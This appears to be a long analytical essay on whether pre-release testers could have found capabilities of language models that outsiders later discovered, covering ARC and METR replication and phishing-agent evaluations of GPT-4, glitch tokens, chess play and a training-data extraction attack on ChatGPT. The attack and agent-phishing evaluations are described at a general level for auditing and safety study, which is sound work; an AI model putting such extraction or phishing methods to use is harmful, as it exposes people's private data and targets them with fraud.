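Kinniment and colleagues, from the same team, partly closed the second gap. They built four agents and tested each on 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file to running a whole phishing attack. An agent using a pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task, while one using the released version and nearly the same scaffold completed four. The difference is large enough to justify OpenAI's caution about versions, although it comes from only one run of each task.

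None of the agents came close to replicating itself. The one that did best researched the wrong person for its phishing email, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website. The tasks were meant to be easier than replication, so these failures left the kind of margin that *Safety Cases* recommends. An outside researcher built his own agent and got similar results, which he described in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*.

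METR (2024) then measured how much further effort would help, using 195 moderately easy tasks. The original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of them in a basic loop. The version from June 2023 reached 30% in the same loop. Adding better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step raised the score to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

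This suggests that ARC did not miss a huge ability by using a simple loop, since ARC too had tested versions trained to follow instructions. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model, so 5% may be too low. METR also had not tried what it called an obvious technique, fine-tuning the model that proposed the actions on human demonstrations. Fine-tuning by a determined user therefore remains the weakest point in the case that GPT-4 was safe in this respect.

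### Whether the effort was enough

ARC's conclusion has held up so far. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a newer model, scored 0% over 100 attempts at replication tasks, although it completed some of the smaller steps.

But that is also knowledge of the outcome, and it can make the tests look better than they were. If someone had fine-tuned GPT-4 into a capable agent in April 2023, critics would have quoted OpenAI's admission that ARC still had experiments to do, and that admission was just as true when nothing happened. Judged by what people knew in March 2023, the testers had chosen a sensible method, pushed it reasonably hard, and reported their result as preliminary. The main shortfall was their access to the model, which OpenAI controlled.

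ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that Richards said the description of ARC's tests in OpenAI's report had inspired him. Auto-GPT therefore doesn't show that the public soon found something the testers had missed, and the 16 days between GPT-4's release and Auto-GPT don't measure how quickly outsiders would have found the idea unaided. They might well have found it soon anyway, since LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software, had already developed independently. When METR ran a version of Auto-GPT on its tasks, the program did noticeably worse than METR's own basic loop with the same model.

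### The objection that early models were unreliable

A defender of the testers could argue that the precursors are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2022, models could use tools in short demonstrations but made too many mistakes to complete long tasks. A tester who read about ReAct would have learned about the method but not that models using it would one day run for hours.

Gwern's formula for the chance of getting every step right, Pⁿ, supports this. The phishing attempt took more than 100 actions. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time would complete 100 actions about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per action, it would succeed 37% of the time. Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, but those that Kinniment and colleagues tested often didn't. One of the four agents ended up repeating itself in more than half of its unfinished tasks.

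Later history also suggests that the models changed more than the method. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the specialized scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had built did no better than METR's standard ones, one of which is a very simple ReAct loop. Meanwhile, Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate of the longest programming tasks models could handle rose from about 4 minutes of human work for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes the progress up to that year to better reasoning, tool use and reliability.

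METR's result doesn't contradict Starace's 28-point difference, because a poor scaffold can hide an ability even when an elaborate one does little better than a good simple loop.

The objection is therefore convincing for long tasks. Someone who tested an agent on GPT-3.5, saw it get stuck in loops and reported a small gain would have been right about GPT-3.5. The objection is much less convincing for tasks that need only one or two calls. PAL made a 2022 model far better at arithmetic with large numbers, without needing a more reliable model. The first plugins showed a similar split. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he used ChatGPT's browsing and code tools every day, but that none of the plugins from other companies had become a habit, though he was describing only his own use (Willison, 2023).

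Some early failures may also have happened because people gave up too soon. After talking with companies that had early access to GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that some applications "may have been possible with GPT-3.5" but that nobody had explored them, because the older model was so sensitive to small changes. A tester with a month could have explored a few of them.

An auditor should therefore grade tool use separately for each task. For exact arithmetic, the papers from before ChatGPT are strong evidence that testers could have found the improvement. For long independent tasks, the same papers show only what testers should have tried. A poor result on one model did not justify skipping the test on the next.

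## Checking the record: discoveries with no clear precursor

Step-by-step prompting and tool use both had published precursors. Some other discoveries apparently had none, and people who doubt that testing can work often cite them. If nobody had written anything similar before a release, testers had nothing to look up. But the reliability of a claim that no precursor exists depends on how well someone searched and what they would have accepted as similar. Most of the discoveries below had closer precursors than people usually report.

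### Website code from GPT-3

Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a press report of a conference talk in which Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, described one such surprise. While training GPT-3, OpenAI found that the model could do things nobody had anticipated, such as speak Italian and write Python code. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that you have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. He worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

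The tweet was probably one that Sharif Shameem posted in mid-July 2020, although the quoted remarks don't name the user. According to Gwern, Shameem found that GPT-3 could write JSX, a form of JavaScript for building web pages, from descriptions such as "5 buttons, each with a random color and number between 1–10". The code often worked or needed only small repairs.

The nearest earlier work is OpenAI's own. Its staff had seen the same model write Python, and Gwern lists code completion among the demonstrations on the original home page of OpenAI's test program. If the capability is "writing short programs from a description", this is grade 1 on the working scale, because only the language was new. There are a few dozen widely used programming languages and each takes minutes to try, so a team testing GPT-3's programming would probably have reached JavaScript in its first week.

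A team with a broader assignment has a better excuse for missing a capability, because every known skill has many related skills and no team could have checked them all. Users also got GPT-3 to write database queries, draw simple charts and match emoji with plausible colors. AIhub collected more demonstrations from July and August 2020, including one that listed what a person can do with a given object.

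But a safety decision doesn't require a complete list. A developer who has watched a model write Python has a reason to test it for cyberattacks, whether or not anyone has tried JavaScript. The example therefore gives Amodei's worry less support than it seems to. The tweet also came about a month into a test program with a waiting list, so the discovery didn't take a million people. Amodei was speaking more than two years later, so his account is weaker evidence than a note from 2020 would be.

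### Glitch tokens

GPT-2 and GPT-3 read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a shared list of 50,257. Each model represents a token with an embedding, a row of numbers that works like a position on a map. Tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together.

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes a discovery made while using these positions to develop a way to generate prompts that lead to a chosen answer. As part of that work, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's center to see what the cluster had in common. The same few strings kept appearing, and they had nothing to do with the clusters. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp". When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT treated it as the word "distribute". Watkins dates this to mid-January 2023 in *‘ petertodd’’s last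 stand*.

They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token on the list. It managed all but a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in groups of 50, and 374 still caused problems. Of these, 241 were merely awkward, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 were "truly weird". When asked to repeat one of these, a model might claim not to hear, reply with an unrelated word or insult the user.

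A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), measured the effect on models whose weights are public. GPT-J repeated all 100 ordinary English words in the test, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The largest GPT-2 model repeated 98 of 100 words and 43 of 85 glitch tokens.

The likely cause is that OpenAI built the token list from one collection of text and trained the models on another, more carefully filtered one. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who count upward together on Reddit, one number per post. Their names appeared often enough to become tokens, but the filtering probably removed their posts, so those tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data.

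This is a behavior more than an ability, because a glitch token makes the model fail at a very easy task and doesn't let anyone do a new one. It therefore doesn't directly threaten an inability argument, but it shows that a strange fault can go unreported in a widely used model for years.

Several people had come close before. A post on GPT-2's embeddings from late 2022 described the crowded spot and suggested that it was a "wastebasket" for strings from machine-readable files. It covered the tokens but did not report the strange replies. Users were swapping examples in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a Twitter thread from February 2, 2023, a few days before Rumbelow and Watkins published. One of them used the replies to work out which models were related. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, a bot whose name is a glitch token, recalled that a text generator had once produced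 the name for no apparent reason, but had not published the observation.

None of this predates GPT-3's release in June 2020. By then, researchers had studied how models represent rare words, and software testers were using fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until something breaks. The grade is therefore 3.

Even so, a tester could have found glitch tokens in 2020. The token list had been public since GPT-2, and asking a model to repeat every entry takes about 14 hours at one query per second. A team looking for faults might well have done this, though a team looking for useful abilities would have had no reason to.

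A later reader of Rumbelow and Watkins observed that the effect stops being surprising once you understand the mechanism, and added that "this smacks of hindsight bias". The same caution applies to the 14-hour figure, because it is easy to calculate if you already know that the list contains something worth finding.

GPT-4 is much easier to judge because it came out in March 2023, more than a month after the list of weird tokens was published. In June, Willison (2023) reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 turned that string into others, such as "JDL". The string was on the list, so this case is grade 1, and checking the whole list would have taken a few minutes.

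### Chess

In the chess case, a tester tried hard and still got a misleading result. Slatton (2023), a programmer, had hoped to get GPT-4 to play chess at a rating of about 1000. He gave the chat version long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step prompting, but it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead.

On September 18, 2023, he tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a new OpenAI model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. This time the prompt was little more than the record of a game, in the standard notation and laid out like a grandmaster's, and the model supplied the next move. It beat a setting of the chess program Stockfish rated about 1700 and lost respectably to one rated about 2000. Slatton estimated its own rating at 1800. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts the result:

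Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A player rated 1800 has an 800-point lead over one rated 1000 and should score about 99% against them.

Other people soon confirmed the result. One programmer had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. *Debunking the Chessboard*, by Mathieu Acher, estimated the model's rating at about 1750 Elo and found illegal moves in 16% of games. The two counts are consistent, because 0.3% of 8,000 moves is 24 illegal moves, which would affect about 13% of the 180 games if each occurred in a different game. Another player made odd moves to reach positions the model could not have memorized, and the model made no illegal moves in that game. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, connected the model to a chess website where anyone could play it, and reported that it could beat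 him.

Slatton blamed GPT-4's failure on the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That is probably only part of the explanation. *Rauno's Shortform* reports Adam Karvonen's finding that many of GPT-4's losses to the instruct model came from illegal moves. It adds that better prompts might narrow the gap, and that the gap is much smaller for other developers' models. Willison (2024) describes later experiments in which giving the model three examples of valid moves greatly improved its play. Having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own also helped.

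For a tester, the awkward part is that Slatton's first attempt already included the techniques that usually help.

The best-known possible precursor dates from 2020, when hobbyists fine-tuned GPT-2 on lists of chess moves. David Noever and colleagues did the same that August with 2.8 million games. GPT-2 learned to produce plausible moves, but only after this fine-tuning, so these experiments alone would get grade 2.

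There were closer precursors by September 2023. *A chess game against GPT-4* (Harth, 2023) describes a game played two days after the model's release. Another user got ChatGPT's default model to a rating of 1402 over 19 online games by giving it the full list of moves each time. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimated ChatGPT's rating at around 1000 with the right prompt, but its author later added a note that this was too low.

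The closest precursor was a tweet by Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI. He had said that GPT-4's chess rating was around 1800 and that he didn't think anyone had published it. Willison also quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. The case is grade 1 because at least one OpenAI employee had already measured or heard about what surprised outsiders.

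Chess strength is harmless, so nobody can blame OpenAI for not mentioning it. But a tester who relied on the chat version of GPT-4 would have reported that the model could not play, and would have been wrong about the underlying model. Chat models may still be uneven at chess. Anand, in *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*, put GPT-5.5 at roughly that rating, though only from an informal test.

### Training data from ChatGPT

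In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they could make ChatGPT recite long passages of its training data word for word, including people's contact details. Chat training normally hides such passages, because it teaches a model to answer in a conversational style. The researchers found an odd instruction that made ChatGPT drop this style and go back to continuing text, and it then copied its training data about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of queries.

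Carlini and another group had already demonstrated extraction in December 2020. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out the passages it seemed to have memorized and confirmed about 600 of them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later, the general method was public, but for a model without chat training, so extraction gets grade 2. But the particular instruction has no known precursor from before the release, so an auditor who writes it into the capability entry will give the entry grade 4.

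In a blog post published with the paper, the researchers wrote that the attack "should've, would've, could've been found earlier". They also pointed out that people had used ChatGPT for an enormous number of hours without noticing it.

The researchers specialize in this kind of attack, so their opinion carries some weight, but they gave it in hindsight. The hours of use are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a user who saw ChatGPT produce a paragraph from someone's website would have had no way of knowing that it was a copy. The researchers had to compare the output with several terabytes of text from the web to be sure.

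OpenAI was in a better position because it had the training data and could have checked any suspicious output against it. Its testers also knew from the GPT-2 work that models memorize text. A competent team therefore had good reason to look for ways around the chat training. It is much less certain that the team would have found this one, which looks like a pointless request.

### Locating photographs with o3

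A more recent discovery had a precursor, though it appeared to have none. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days users were posting examples of it working out where a photograph had been taken. The model could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it, and it sometimes identified the place from vegetation, road markings or a menu. Many people were impressed, but also alarmed because this could help a stalker.

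OpenAI had tested for the same ability a year and a half earlier, measuring how well GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, could tell where a photograph was taken. The GPT-4V system card, published in September 2023, names the privacy risk and says the model could seldom narrow a location down further than the city. The same year, Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford presented PIGEON, a system trained only for this task, which beat one of the world's best players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr.

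When TechCrunch compared o3 with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it found that GPT-4o usually gave the same correct answer, and faster. The case is clearly grade 1, since users had noticed an old ability because the new model made it entertaining to watch. TechCrunch also reported that OpenAI's safety report for o3 did not address the issue. If so, OpenAI can't explain the omission by saying the ability was unforeseeable.

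### How the wording changes the grade

The grade depends heavily on how the auditor describes the discovery. The table lists a broad and a narrow description of each case, with a grade for the strongest precursor known from before the first release at issue.

| Broad description | Grade | Narrow description | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writes short programs | 1 | GPT-3 writes JSX for a web page | 4 |
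| Odd inputs make GPT-3 misbehave | 3 | GPT-3 can't repeat certain tokens | 4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays legal chess | 1 | It plays at a rating of about 1800 | 1, if Power's remark counts |
| ChatGPT reveals its training data | 2 | One particular instruction makes it do so | 4 |
| o3 locates photographs | 1 | o3 does so without a famous landmark in view | 1 |

The same evidence can put website code at either end of the scale, depending on how broadly the ability is described. A critic of OpenAI will prefer the broad description and a defender the narrow one, and both can be sincere. The capability entry described earlier, which names a task and leaves out the technique, rules out the narrow wording for ChatGPT's training data but doesn't settle how broad the task should be. For a safety decision, the most useful test is whether the broader ability would have led a tester to run the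 same checks. The ability to write Python passes that test as a precursor to writing JavaScript, since both call for checks on cyberattacks.

Any discovery has a precursor if the standard of likeness is loose enough. One reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* dismissed glitch tokens as a case of hubness, a known effect in which a few items lie close to almost everything else, and gave the example of a music search system that kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song. Hubness may help explain why the tokens gathered near the centers of clusters, but the music example would not have led anyone to expect GPT-3 to insult people. Another reader cited a 2019 paper on worst-case prompts as doing "the same thing". Its method resembles the one Rumbelow and Watkins were developing to generate prompts, but the paper apparently doesn't report the tokens they found along the way.

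An auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance which features have to match. Three are usually enough: the task, the method used to get the model to do it, and the kind of model. The Joni Mitchell example matches none of them. Noever's work on GPT-2 matches the task and roughly the kind of model, but it used fine-tuning, while Slatton used a prompt.

### What a search can miss

A search can also miss a precursor that exists. Laboratories keep many results private, and some reach the public only by accident. If Power hadn't answered a question on Twitter, the chess case would look like a discovery by outsiders. The detail about chess games in GPT-4's training data appeared in a paper on a different subject, months after people began arguing about where the ability came from.

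Posts and models also disappear. OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, so that it no longer mishandled the tokens Rumbelow and Watkins had listed, and it withdrew the older GPT-3 models in January 2024. If someone now produces a screenshot of a glitch token from 2021, an auditor can no longer check it by testing the same model.

Earlier work may also use different words. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, people were soon calling the strings glitch, aberrant, forbidden, unspeakable or cursed tokens, while the researchers mostly said "weird tokens". All of these names came after the discovery, so searching for them would miss a 2021 complaint that GPT-3 "won't say" a username. A searcher has to use the words of someone who didn't understand what they had seen. Familiar terms can also mislead. "Regurgitation" often refers to a model reciting its training data, but in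 the chess experiments that Willison describes, it means repeating the earlier moves.

A simple calculation shows how much an unsuccessful search should count. Let q be the probability, before searching, that a precursor exists, and s the probability that the search would find it if it did. Then:

Probability that one exists after a failed search = q(1 − s) ÷ (1 − qs)

If the probability q that a precursor exists is 50% before the search, and the search would find 80% of existing precursors, finding none lowers the probability to about 17%. If the search would find only 30% of them, the probability is still about 41%, so the auditor has learned little.

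An auditor can estimate s by trying the same method on cases with a known answer. For example, searching published papers for the name that a technique later received would have missed the July 2020 forum posts on step-by-step prompting, so that method deserves little trust in cases where the answer is unknown.

### Reporting the search

Anyone who claims that a discovery had no precursor should report where they searched, what dates they covered, which terms they used, how close the nearest match was, and what they couldn't search. The table shows what such a report might contain for glitch tokens.

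| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Places | Research papers, LessWrong, Twitter and the Reddit forums about GPT-3, with archived copies where pages have gone |
| Dates | Up to June 11, 2020, for GPT-3, and up to November 30, 2022, for ChatGPT |
| Terms | Later names ("glitch token"), the strings themselves, and plain complaints ("won't repeat", "can't say") |
| Nearest match | Research on how models represent rare words. The kind of model matches, but nobody reported strange replies |
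| Not searched | OpenAI's internal records, private chats and deleted posts |

With these entries, another person can repeat and extend the search. The conclusion should read "none found" instead of "none exists" and include a date, because old posts and internal documents may surface years later.

The last entry matters most when the developer makes the claim, because only the developer can search its own messages and test logs. If a company says that nobody could have anticipated an ability but hasn't searched those records, it has skipped the kind of source that held the closest precursor in two of these five cases.

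## Counting the ideas that did not work

Testers would have had a long list of things to try before release, most of them useless. A search for precursors leaves out the useless ones because it starts from a technique that worked. Nobody searches the forum posts of 2020 for early versions of techniques that never worked, so the right idea seems to have been the only one the testers had. A precursor shows that somebody could have the idea, but not that a tester would have picked it from the list. To judge whether five engineers would have found step-by-step prompting in a month, an auditor therefore needs a rough estimate of how long the list was.

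### One winner or any winner

Suppose a team has 500 plausible ideas, 5 of which would work, and has time to try 50. These numbers are invented but not extravagant. Two dozen test sets with 20 ideas for each come to about 500, and five engineers can try 50 ideas in a month if each takes one person two days. If they choose at random:

Chance of trying one named winner = 50 ÷ 500 = 10%

Chance of trying at least one winner ≈ 1 − (1 − 50/500)⁵ = 41%

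The winning idea takes two days to try, but the team would need five months to have an even chance of reaching it and ten months to be sure. A judge who is shown only that idea sees the two days and wonders why nobody did the work. The team would need about 65 tries, or less than six weeks, to have an even chance of reaching any of the five ideas that work.

The table shows how the two chances change with the numbers.

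| Plausible ideas | Ideas that work | Ideas tried | Chance of trying a named winner | Chance of trying at least one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 10% | 41% |
| 500 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 88% |
| 500 | 5 | 200 | 40% | 92% |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 50 | 1% | 5% |

A capability is easier to find when the list of ideas to try is short, when many of them work, or when each one is quick to try. A team working only on GPT-3's arithmetic might have had 40 ideas and tried them all. Finding one that works is also easier because such ideas are often variants of each other, as the step-by-step phrases were.

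Real testers don't choose at random, and a precursor can affect what they try. If an earlier paper made the winning idea ten times as likely as any other to be the team's next choice, its chance of being among the 50 would rise from 10% to about 65%. A discouraging result on a smaller model would lower that chance.

A team can also try an idea that works and fail to notice. Nye and colleagues nearly discarded a good result because of a scoring rule. If a team overlooks half of the working ideas it tries, its chance of finding a specific one falls to 5%, and its chance of finding at least one falls to about 23%.

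### How long the list might be

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) went through 4,247 records for *The Prompt Report*, kept 1,565 and listed 58 prompting techniques for text. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 29, so the total depends heavily on what one counts as a separate technique.

Neither figure is the number of ideas that a tester faced in June 2020. Some of the 58 are refinements of step-by-step prompting, which nobody could have listed before the original existed. But researchers seldom publish a technique that did nothing, so the surveys leave out most of the failures. They also don't show what share of the published techniques work. Schulhoff and colleagues compared only six of them, using 2,800 exam questions and a version of GPT-3.5. Asking the model to think step by step gave worse results than just asking the question, while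 adding worked examples gave the best results.

Their most useful evidence on the cost of searching is a diary. An experienced prompt writer, the survey's lead author, spent about 20 hours getting GPT-4 to recognize signs of entrapment, a feeling linked to suicide risk, in posts from an online support forum. He recorded 47 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, his score went from 0 to 0.53. The diary describes 16 hand-made variations after the first prompt that worked at all, and only two of them set a new best score. (Several of the others were deliberate removals, to see which parts of the prompt mattered.)

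He found one improvement by accident, when he pasted an email explaining the project into the prompt twice. When he removed the second copy, the score fell to 0.45. Pasting the background material in three times didn't help, and changing the names in the email made the results worse. Anyone shown the final prompt could copy it in a minute without learning about the hours of failed attempts. Some of these differences may be noise, since running the same prompt again could change the score by as much as 0.04.

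A program that searches for prompts automatically then needed only 16 rounds to beat his best prompt on posts that neither had used for development. An auditor who gives a 2026 team such a program should therefore allow that team far more tries than a 2020 team.

An auditor must also count successful and failed ideas by the same rule. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested a claim from social media that models give better answers when the user offers a tip, using five versions that ranged from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000. An auditor who counts these as one idea must also count step-by-step prompting as one idea, whatever the wording. Counting the tips separately and the step-by-step phrases together would make the testers' task look harder than it was.

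For GPT-3, an auditor could choose a few forums, read everything posted there about prompting language models before June 2020, and list every suggestion, whether or not it resembles the one that eventually worked. The list would still be too short, because people post their successes more often than their failures, but it would at least show some of the alternatives to the successful idea.

### Popular tricks that did little

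A prompting trick can look convincing to the person who finds it and still be useless. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether polite prompts work better. They gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 very hard science questions. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt.

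GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all 198 questions, the differences largely canceled out. The researchers compared the prompts in six ways, using two models and three standards for counting a question as answered correctly. Only one comparison showed a significant gap, of 6.6 points.

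A user who tried politeness on the first of these questions could have posted an honest report of a repeatable success. To a tester reading forums in 2020, that post would have looked much like one about having a character work through a sum. We can tell them apart now because researchers later tested both ideas on hundreds of problems.

Sometimes the selection happens inside a paper. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) introduced the practice of adding lines such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts, and claimed a relative improvement of 115% on one group of tasks. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) found that this figure came from choosing the best of 11 emotional lines. The average improvement across all 11 on those tasks was 4.42%.

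They then tested this and several other published claims on six models, using 750 reasoning problems they had checked by hand. Adding emotional lines and telling the model to act as an expert each changed accuracy by about one percent, which was not significant. Having the model read the question twice helped two of the six models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family. A later paper, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), also found that a fixed emotional opening usually makes little difference on average, although choosing a suitable emotion for each question gave more reliable gains.

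Vaugrante and colleagues also tested "Let's think step by step", and its average effect was zero. Two years earlier, the same phrase had more than quadrupled a GPT-3 model's score on one set of word problems. Newer models often write out their steps without being asked, which probably explains part of the change, though the researchers saw no clear benefit on the older GPT-3.5 either. Their ordinary prompt also allowed any text before the final answer, so the models could write out their steps there too. A technique that fails in 2024 may therefore have worked in 2020. An auditor who wants to know how many of a 2020 team's ideas would have worked has to test them on the team's own model, or one as close to it as possible.

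### When several people find the same thing

If several groups find the same trick independently, it was probably not a one-in-a-million idea, however long the list of ideas was.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He could point to a 1922 list of about 150 independent discoveries and inventions. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiple and that those made only once need a special explanation. For example, Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again.

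Step-by-step prompting fits the pattern, since game players and researchers seem to have discovered it independently. Another example is prompt repetition, in which the user includes the whole prompt twice. A model like GPT processes text from left to right, so it processes the start of a prompt without access to the end. Repeating the prompt lets it process the start again with the end available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. In the most extreme case, it raised a small Google model's score from 21% to 97% on a task that required picking the 25th name from a list of 50.

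Leviathan and colleagues mention three other groups that had worked independently on something similar, the first of which posted its paper in September 2023. Counting Leviathan and colleagues' own work and the accidentally duplicated email, people came across roughly the same idea five times in a little over two years. But one of the groups had repeated only the question part of the prompt and found no gain. A tester who tried that version would have ruled out the idea.

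The example also shows that an idea can be rediscovered without having been found quickly. Anyone could have pasted a prompt into GPT-3 twice in 2020, yet the earliest of these papers came out three years later. Repeating the prompt also doesn't always help. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found no benefit on the models and multiple-choice questions they used. The results may differ partly because Leviathan and colleagues designed two of their tasks to show the technique at its best.

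Merton's argument also has a selection problem, because a list of famous double discoveries leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at attempts to count both kinds. Scientists' answers to a 1966 survey implied that someone else would finish first on about 2.5% of projects. A study of protein structures found more than one team working on the same thing in 2.9% of cases. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a better than even chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. These rates are probably too low for something as useful as step-by-step prompting, because important ideas seem much more likely to be discovered independently, and a prompt takes minutes to try while a protein structure can take years. They are still a reason not to assume that someone else would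 always have found the idea.

To turn rediscoveries into a chance per searcher, an auditor has to know how many people were searching:

Estimated chance per searcher = number who found it independently ÷ number who searched

If three out of 30 groups found a trick, each group's estimated chance of finding it was 10%. If three out of 3,000 users found it, each user's estimated chance was 0.1%, and a team of five such users would have had about a 0.5% chance. Three independent discoveries sound equally impressive in both cases. The number of searchers is usually harder to get than the number of discoveries, because people who looked and found nothing leave few records.

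Shared exposure can make the estimate wrong even when the numbers are right. For example, two people might read the same post and each later remember having had the idea alone, so one discovery looks like two. People who never communicate may still have the same cues. Merton wrote that scientists far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces".

Suppose that 20 groups look for a trick, and the only four that find it are the four that had played a game that suggests it. The overall success rate is 20%, but it is 100% for groups that had played the game and 0% for the rest. The four discoveries would be strong evidence that testers who had played the game should have found the trick, but almost no evidence that testers who had only run fixed lists of questions should have. AI Dungeon may have been such a game. For each rediscovery, an auditor should record the date, what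 the discoverer had read or used, and whether the testers had access to the same things before the release.

### Knowing that something will work

The team with 500 ideas has only a 10% chance of trying the winner that later becomes famous, but it can be almost certain that some winners remain to be found. After 50 tries, an average of 4.5 of the five winners are left, and the chance that the team has found all five is less than one in 100,000. Outsiders with more time will find some of the rest. A developer can therefore expect its model to improve after release without knowing how.

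This prediction depends on knowing that a few ideas in every few hundred work, and by how much. The best evidence on the size of the gains comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. They reviewed methods that people apply to a model after its main training, including prompts, tools, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning. Because different papers use different tests, they converted each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model:

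Compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to reach the improved score without the method ÷ compute actually used

A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as training the model with five times the compute. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on several tests even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from Toolformer's method on those tests was more than 20. Most of the other figures are also lower bounds.

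| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of many programs to submit | About 6 | Programming |
| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 | Many kinds |
| WebGPT's browser | More than 13 | Answering questions |
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 | Facts, math and dates |
| A second model choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 | Math |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned-up technical text, plus a majority vote | More than 6 | Science and technology |
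| The same | More than 2,000 | Math |

Most of the methods gained more than 5, and many gained more than 20. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, although some methods increased the compute needed for each answer, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. The largest gain, more than 3,900, came from training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It applies only to following instructions, and the same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

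Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. All their examples are methods that worked, so the figures estimate how much a successful method adds, not how much a typical idea would. The gain from a successful method is more useful for a safety decision, because users will keep the methods that work and forget the others. However, the figures date from 2023 and may no longer hold.

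### Whether the gap has narrowed

Prompting tricks do much less for recent models that reason before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. Preet and colleagues compared eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 480,927 answers across all their models. On eight models that they didn't ask to reason, five prompts designed to bring out reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points, with no significant differences among the five. On four models with built-in reasoning, none of these prompts changed accuracy by more than about half a point.

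A tester can still miss a lot by choosing the wrong settings. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Allowing eight times as much reasoning then added at most another 2.1 points. Reasoning once took a clever prompt but is now an option that the developer documents, so leaving it off would be much harder to excuse than overlooking a prompt phrase in 2020.

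One explanation for the smaller gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Some people argue that this now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach, at least on tasks like those used in training. They accept that models may still underperform on messier work, where success is hard to check, but think a tester can allow for that by assuming the model could do as well there as on its training tasks. They also think using more computing power on each answer could bring only limited gains, perhaps as much as another 6 to 12 months of progress would.

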